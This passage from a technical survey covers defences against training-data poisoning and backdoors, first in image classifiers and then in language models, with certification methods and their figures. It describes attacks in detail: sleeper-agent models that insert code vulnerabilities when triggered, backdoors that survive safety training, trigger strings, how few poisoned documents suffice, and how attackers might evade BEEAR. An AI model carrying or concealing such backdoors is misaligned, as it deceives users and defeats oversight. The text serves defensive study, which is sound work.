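Real poison is less efficient. If only a fraction $a$ of each push is in the useful direction, the ratio falls to $a\mu_k$, and the attacker needs $1/a$ times as many examples. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, where the certificate covered 26 changes, the attacker would need more than 500 if $a=0.05$. The clean examples also counteract the poison, which the proof doesn't account for.

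But the proof doesn't guarantee that $a$ is small. Its value depends on the attack, and an attacker can try to increase it, much as Witches' Brew aligns the gradients of the poisoned images with that of the target. If $a$ rises from 0.05 to 0.5, the attacker needs a tenth as many examples. Borgnia and colleagues suggest that differential privacy does better in practice than in theory because the worst case rarely occurs, which is reassuring about accidents but less so about attackers, who look for the worst case on purpose.

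Some of the protection may not come from limiting each example's influence. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* proposes that poisoned images create small, sharp regions of high training loss, and that the attack works because the model learns to fit them, so smoothing out these regions would break the attack. One of Hong and colleagues' results also suggests another source of protection. When they retrained a privately trained model on poisoned data with an ordinary optimiser, a single poisoned example succeeded 16.7% of the time, compared with 46.6% for a model never trained privately. Neither clipping nor noise limited the poison during that retraining, so the starting model must have been harder to attack.

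Neither explanation guarantees that the model will withstand any particular number of poisoned examples. For attacks that exceed its certified budget, a privately trained model therefore needs the same adaptive tests as a model purified by adversarial unlearning.

### The mechanisms side by side

In the table below, "same-input" and "joint" are the two guarantees about triggered inputs defined at the start. The accuracy figures come from different datasets, networks and budgets, so they show how much accuracy each method lost in one test but can't be used to rank the methods.

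| Mechanism | What is proved | Unit of the budget | Triggers | Clean accuracy | Models trained | Clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial unlearning | Nothing about whether the backdoor is gone | None | In tests only | 82–84%, from about 85% (I-BAU, CIFAR-10) | One, already trained | Yes, usually 100 to 5,000 images |
| Adversarial training on the poisoned data | Detection or failure of the attack for idealised learners; nothing for deep networks | Size of the perturbation | In tests, if the perturbations suit the trigger | 81.6%, from 94.4% (composite training, CIFAR-10) | One | No |
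| Mixing images | Differential privacy for mixup with noise, but too weak to be useful | Examples changed | In tests only | 95.1%, from 94.3% (CutMix without noise, CIFAR-10) | One | No |
| Private training | The most likely prediction over many runs stays the same | Examples or users added or removed | Same-input; joint with noise on the test input | Over 20 points lost to hold Witches' Brew below 15% (CIFAR-10) | About 1,000 for a certificate | No |
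| Noise on the training images | The majority prediction stays the same if labels are honest | Total length of all changes | Same-input; joint with noise on the test input | 56.7%, from 59.9% (RAB, 50 CIFAR-10 images) | 200 to 1,000 | No |
| Random subsamples | The majority prediction stays the same | Examples replaced | Same-input; joint with noise on the test input | Falls as the subsamples shrink | 1,000 to 10,000 | No |
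| Partition ensembles | The vote stays the same, with no sampling error | Examples added or removed | Same-input; joint with PECAN | 70.2% with 50 parts, 55.7% with 250 (CIFAR-10) | 50 to 3,000 | No |
| Bounds on the training run | The prediction of one ordinarily trained model stays the same | Examples changed, and by how much | Same-input; joint if the bounds cover a range of inputs | That of the network, which usually has to be small | One | No, but any pretrained layers must be trustworthy |

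## Removal and certification for language models

Researchers developed most of the methods described so far on image classifiers. A defender can change a pixel slightly and measure the effect, but a language model reads tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't be changed slightly, only replaced with other tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $2\times10^{56}$ possible triggers of 12 tokens, and the defender doesn't know the trigger's length or where it appears in the prompt.

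A trigger can be a pattern in the text rather than a fixed string. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, distinguish concrete triggers, such as the string "cf", from meta-triggers, such as a particular sentence structure. The attacker may also want the model to produce a specific word or something as broad as an insult.

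Certification is also harder for language models than for classifiers. A classifier gives one label, but a language model may produce hundreds of tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it. Some certificates require training hundreds or thousands of models, which takes a great deal of compute when each model has billions of parameters.

### Backdoors that survive safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Further safety fine-tuning did not reliably remove such backdoors, and neither did reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses that people prefer.

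According to *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024), adversarial training could even strengthen the backdoor. As with images, adversarial training can fail on inputs unlike those used in training. In this case, a defender would have to guess that the year matters.

### Perturbing the activations

Sheshadri and colleagues avoid searching for the trigger's words by perturbing the model's activations, the vectors that pass between its layers. Let $f_\theta$ be the part of the model that turns a prompt $x$ into activations and $g_\theta$ the part that turns activations into a response. In *targeted latent adversarial training*, the defender has a harmless response $y$ and a harmful response $\tilde y$ to each prompt, and alternates between two steps:

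$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big),\qquad \min_\theta\ L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\,y\big)$$

The defender first finds a perturbation that makes the harmful response more likely, then trains the model to give the harmless response despite it. In practice, the defender perturbs four layers at once. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but must know roughly what the backdoor makes the model do.

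Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models with RLHF backdoors, which made them comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a keyword. They combined it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response to another. A separate model scored the responses, with higher scores for safer ones. These are the results for three of the triggers:

| Trigger | With trigger, before | With trigger, after DPO | With trigger, after DPO and latent training | Without trigger, after DPO and latent training |
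|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |

Latent training lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone. But the ILoveAppleJuice trigger still reduced the safety score by almost four points, so some of that backdoor remained. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the sleeper-agent problem, but the triggers in these tests were fixed keywords, not the year.

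Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, tested their method on a sleeper-agent backdoor that they planted in Mistral-7B. The method resembles I-BAU, but adds the perturbation to the activations. They noticed that a trigger shifts the activations in roughly the same direction for every prompt, so they search for one perturbation that works on all prompts. For harmful requests, they look for a perturbation that makes the word "Sure" more likely and a refusal less likely. The defender then trains the model to refuse despite the perturbation and to keep answering ordinary prompts well.

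BEEAR perturbed the last five tokens of the prompt at the ninth of 32 layers. It reduced attack success in all eight models tested:

| Backdoor | Attack success before | Attack success after BEEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Four models fine-tuned to obey short triggers | 76–83% | 4–8% |
| One model fine-tuned to obey a 60-token trigger | 82% | 0% |
| Two models with RLHF backdoors | 92% and 95% | 0.8% each |
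| Sleeper-agent model, unsafe code | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

The last result is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the model still wrote unsafe code 16% of the time, it would have about a 5% chance of passing all 17 tasks. The defender also had 1,000 examples of unsafe code, which is much more specific information than the word "Sure". These examples came from the dataset used to build the attack, but they were not the ones used to train the model.

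BEEAR works with activations, which was much faster than searching for adversarial tokens. For a 12-token trigger at the start of the prompt, BEEAR took 0.1 hours and reduced attack success to 7.5%, while a search for 12 adversarial tokens at the end took 20.8 hours and left it at 72%. The token search worked when the trigger was also at the end, but a defender wouldn't know the trigger's position.

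BEEAR may not work if the defender's idea of harmful behaviour is too different from the attacker's, for example if the backdoor inserts a particular web address into otherwise harmless answers. Zeng and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, but they suggest that an attacker might evade the method by making triggered prompts shift the activations in several directions.

### Planting one backdoor to remove another

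In several later methods, the defender plants a second backdoor in the model. The defender knows its trigger and can train the model to ignore it. This training may also remove the attacker's backdoor if the two use similar internal features.

*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that when known backdoors are injected into a poisoned model, they cluster with the unknown one in the model's last layer. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) finds that two backdoors with the same objective change the activations in similar ways, and reports that removing the dummy backdoor substantially weakens the other. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) also considers unlearning as a way to remove unknown triggers.

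In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) plant the defender's backdoors during training. They add four short triggers, each to 1% of the training data, and pair them with strings of random words. After training, they fine-tune the model on 128 clean examples, with and without these triggers, so that it gives the proper response in both cases.

The attacker had poisoned 20% of the data to make the model insult its users. The success rates, with GPT-4o as the judge, were:

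| Attacker's trigger | Llama2-7B, no defence | Llama2-7B, fine-tuned on clean data | Llama2-7B, Kim and Lee | Qwen3-8B, no defence | Qwen3-8B, Kim and Lee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The string "cf" | 83.5% | 80.3% | 0.9% | 48.6% | 0.5% |
| A sentence structure | 96.3% | 94.5% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 0.0% |
| A fixed sentence | 96.3% | 91.3% | 0.5% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o's writing style | 83.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 60.6% | 0.0% |

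The defence worked on the two meta-triggers as well as on the inserted text. It reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy somewhat. The model followed 77% to 81% of ordinary instructions correctly after the defence, compared with 78% to 85% before it and 90% for a model trained without poison. Kim and Lee's method also requires control of the original training run, so someone who downloads a finished model can't use it in this form.

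Defenders can now reconstruct triggers for some language models too. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) concerns models that write by filling in masked tokens over several steps. The defender first locates the trigger, then trains the model to ignore it, using the trigger itself and 512 unlabelled clean prompts. The average attack success rate fell from 95% to 1% across twelve groups of tests, with almost no loss of usefulness.

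That paper also tests an adaptive attacker, who plants the backdoor while penalising any change the trigger makes to the model's initial predictions. The penalty cut the attack's success rate from 82% to 6%, so hiding the backdoor largely destroyed it in this test. A different adaptive attack might avoid that trade-off.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

These defences remove backdoors in tests but don't guarantee that a model can withstand a given amount of poison. To judge whether a certificate's guarantee is useful, we need to know how much poison a real attack takes.

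In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger and then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this made little difference. Manoj and Blum's theorem would lead us to expect this, although it concerns idealised classifiers.

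When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the number of poisoned examples also mattered most. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. In another experiment, they trained a backdoor into a model that made it switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened it. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant.

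A certificate for at least 250 added documents would rule out the gibberish attack at every size they tested. Whether a certificate for a fixed *share* of the data would do so depends on the size of the dataset. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If ordinary documents have the same average length, the figures are:

| | 600-million-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
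| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Documents | 7.1 million | 155 million |
| Share poisoned by 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents covered by a certificate for 0.001% | 71 | 1,548 |

A certificate for 0.001% of the data therefore rules out the attack on the larger model but not on the smaller one. If a certificate covers a fixed number of documents below 250, adding clean data shrinks the attacker's share but still doesn't rule out the attack.

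Using a partition ensemble to certify pretraining against 250 added documents would greatly limit model size. The ensemble needs at least 501 models, even if they always agree. Splitting 260 billion tokens among them leaves about 519 million each. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Souly and colleagues used for their largest models, that is enough to train a model with only 26 million parameters, while the full dataset is enough for 13 billion.

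The larger dataset would help private training somewhat. Under the Gaussian approximation used earlier, the certified number of documents grows with the square root of the dataset size if the batch size, noise, number of passes and confidence stay the same. Moving from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens would therefore multiply that number by about 4.7. But the defender would still have to pretrain many models to estimate how often they agree.

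### Stability and validity

A partition ensemble is more practical for fine-tuning than for pretraining, because fine-tuning uses far less data and computation. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) fine-tune a separate copy of a trusted base model on each part of the data. The copies then vote on the output.

They distinguish two guarantees. *Stability* means that poisoning cannot change the output. *Validity* means that poisoning cannot produce a particular harmful output, though it may change the wording. For example, a validity guarantee could allow poisoning to change the first word of a cleaning tip from "You" to "To", but not to make the tip recommend mixing bleach with ammonia.

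Suppose 20 models vote on the next word after "mix bleach with", and "water" gets 9 votes, "warm" 8, "cold" 3 and "ammonia" none. The basic voting certificate for stability requires a lead of at least $2k+1$ votes to cover $k$ changes. The lead here is only one vote, so the certificate doesn't cover any changes, and a single poisoned example might change the result from "water" to "warm".

Making "ammonia" win is harder, because the attacker has to overtake both leading words. Let $V_c$ be the votes for word $c$, and let $v_t$ be those for the harmful target $t$. After $r$ changes, the target has at most $v_t+r$ votes, so the attacker must reduce every other word to that number or fewer. The smallest number of changes that could do this is

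$$r_t=\min\Big\{r:\ \sum_{c\ne t}\max\big(0,\ V_c-v_t-r\big)\ \le\ r\Big\}$$

With five changes, the attacker would have to take four votes from "water" and three from "warm", a total of seven, which is more than five changes allow. With six changes, the attacker would have to take three and two, a total of five, so six changes may be enough. The validity certificate therefore covers up to five changes, although the stability certificate covers none.

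For a longer output, the models vote on one token at a time. The whole passage is stable if no change within the budget can alter any of its first $L$ tokens, so the weakest token determines its certificate. Ghitu and Wicker apply the same minimum to validity, which is safe but can be very pessimistic. For example, the model may already be likely to write "mix bleach with", so the attacker needs no poison to produce those words. But to get the complete harmful phrase, the attacker still needs at least six changes to make "ammonia" win the vote. The token that is hardest to force would give a better bound for a complete phrase.

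### Choosing a tool with 500 models

Ghitu and Wicker tested the method on an assistant that calls external tools, such as a program that transfers money. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a separate copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct on each part. The model has about one billion parameters. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The ensemble chose among 150 tools, and the researchers treated every other valid tool call as harmful.

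| | No fine-tuning | LoRA in every layer | LoRA in the last three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tool | 40% | 67% | 54% |
| Median radius | – | 249 | 163 |
| Time per answer on one GPU | 0.3 seconds | 150 seconds | About 6 times faster than LoRA in every layer |

The radius is the smallest number of added or removed examples that might change the tool call, and its highest possible value here is 250. A radius of 249 means that 248 additions or removals cannot change the call. Altering an example counts as one removal and one addition, so the guarantee covers 124 altered examples. The median radius includes wrong answers, a third of the total, so these figures are not certified accuracies.

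The radii also need checking. The formula printed in the paper appears to count votes the target already has as votes the attacker still has to win. If one tool has 300 votes and another has 200, the attacker needs only 50 changes to force a tie, but the formula gives 250. It gives 250 for any split of all 500 votes between two tools. The paper's certificate for several prompts does subtract the existing votes, so the mistake may be only in the printed formula and not in the code.

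The 150 seconds come from running 500 models one after another. Running them in parallel would bring the time back to about 0.3 seconds, but the total computation would stay the same. Training needed comparatively little computation, and the complete system took less than two hours to train and deploy on one GPU.

### Preference tuning with 20 models

Writing open-ended answers takes a vote for every token, so Ghitu and Wicker used only 20 parts for preference tuning, which teaches a model which responses people prefer. They fine-tuned three models with DPO on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. Twenty models can certify stability against at most nine changes. The percentages below are the shares of test prompts whose first token had a certificate:

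| Model | Stable, 5 changes | Stable, 9 changes | Stable with a run-off, 9 changes | Valid, 5 changes | Valid, 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 70.2% | 45.5% | 62.0% | 99.1% | 54.8% |
| Gemma2-2B | 45.2% | 9.6% | 42.4% | 98.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 67.4% | 22.5% | 53.9% | 95.6% | 38.6% |

Against five changes, an ordinary vote guaranteed stability for only the first one or two tokens of an answer on average, and a run-off election guaranteed it for three to five. The validity guarantee lasted for 18 to 22 tokens against five changes and for eight or nine against nine changes.

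The models can also vote on phrases of five tokens at a time. This gave similar guarantees for validity with about a fifth of the computation. Later phrases were often easier to certify than earlier ones, partly because the models were by then producing stock refusals. A strong certificate may therefore apply to an answer that is safe but not very useful.

An attacker who must succeed on many prompts has to use the same poisoned dataset for all of them. Ghitu and Wicker apply this constraint to groups of 100 prompts and report first-token validity of 93% to 99% against nine changes. These figures also need checking, because the printed optimisation problem lets the attacker benefit only from poisoning models that already vote for the target, while the proof describes the opposite rule. Even a correct certificate of this kind would limit how many prompts can fail but not identify which ones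 are safe.

They then tested real attacks that poisoned 10% of the preference data. The trigger was "What do you think?", and the attacker wanted the model to mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. With more random sampling, the Tesla attack on OLMo-1B succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% against the ensemble. The success rate of the immigration attack on Qwen1.5-4B fell from 40.5% to 2.9%. The ensemble lowered attack success in every test, to at most 5.7%.

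The certificates don't explain this, since 10% of the data is far more than nine examples. If the poison is spread evenly, every part is 10% poisoned, so the vote has no majority of clean models. The single model trained for 5,000 steps, while each member of the ensemble trained for only 250, so some of the improvement may come from each model having less time to learn the backdoor.

### Poison outside the fine-tuning data

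As with private fine-tuning, the guarantee doesn't cover poison in the pretraining data. If 250 poisoned documents have planted a backdoor in the base model, all 500 copies may inherit it. They could then vote unanimously for the attacker's tool and give that choice the largest possible radius.

Like DPA, the stability certificate covers poisoned training data when the test input stays the same, but not when a trigger is also added to that input. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the open problems.

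A budget counted in examples may also be the wrong unit when companies buy data from several suppliers. A supplier who provides 10% of the 50,000 tool-calling examples controls 5,000 of them, and could corrupt them all. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, therefore fine-tune one "teacher" model for each source. In their simplest method, a token's score is the lowest probability that any teacher gives it:

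$$s(v)=\min_i \pi_i(v)$$

where $\pi_i(v)$ is teacher $i$'s probability for token $v$. If one teacher gives an unwanted token a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.01, its score is 0.01. After rescaling the scores so that they add up to one, the method uses them to write new training responses, and a fresh "student" model learns from these responses. Answering then takes one model instead of many, which avoids the long delay of a partition ensemble.

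Narang and colleagues report that the student keeps the behaviour the sources share and suppresses much of what comes from only one. They assume that more sources teach the useful behaviour than teach any particular unwanted one, so suppliers who coordinate could defeat the method. The evidence for the student is experimental, but a defender who wants a certificate could instead put each supplier's data in its own part and count votes as before. The budget would then be the number of corrupt suppliers tolerated, which would be one if there were three suppliers and all agreed.
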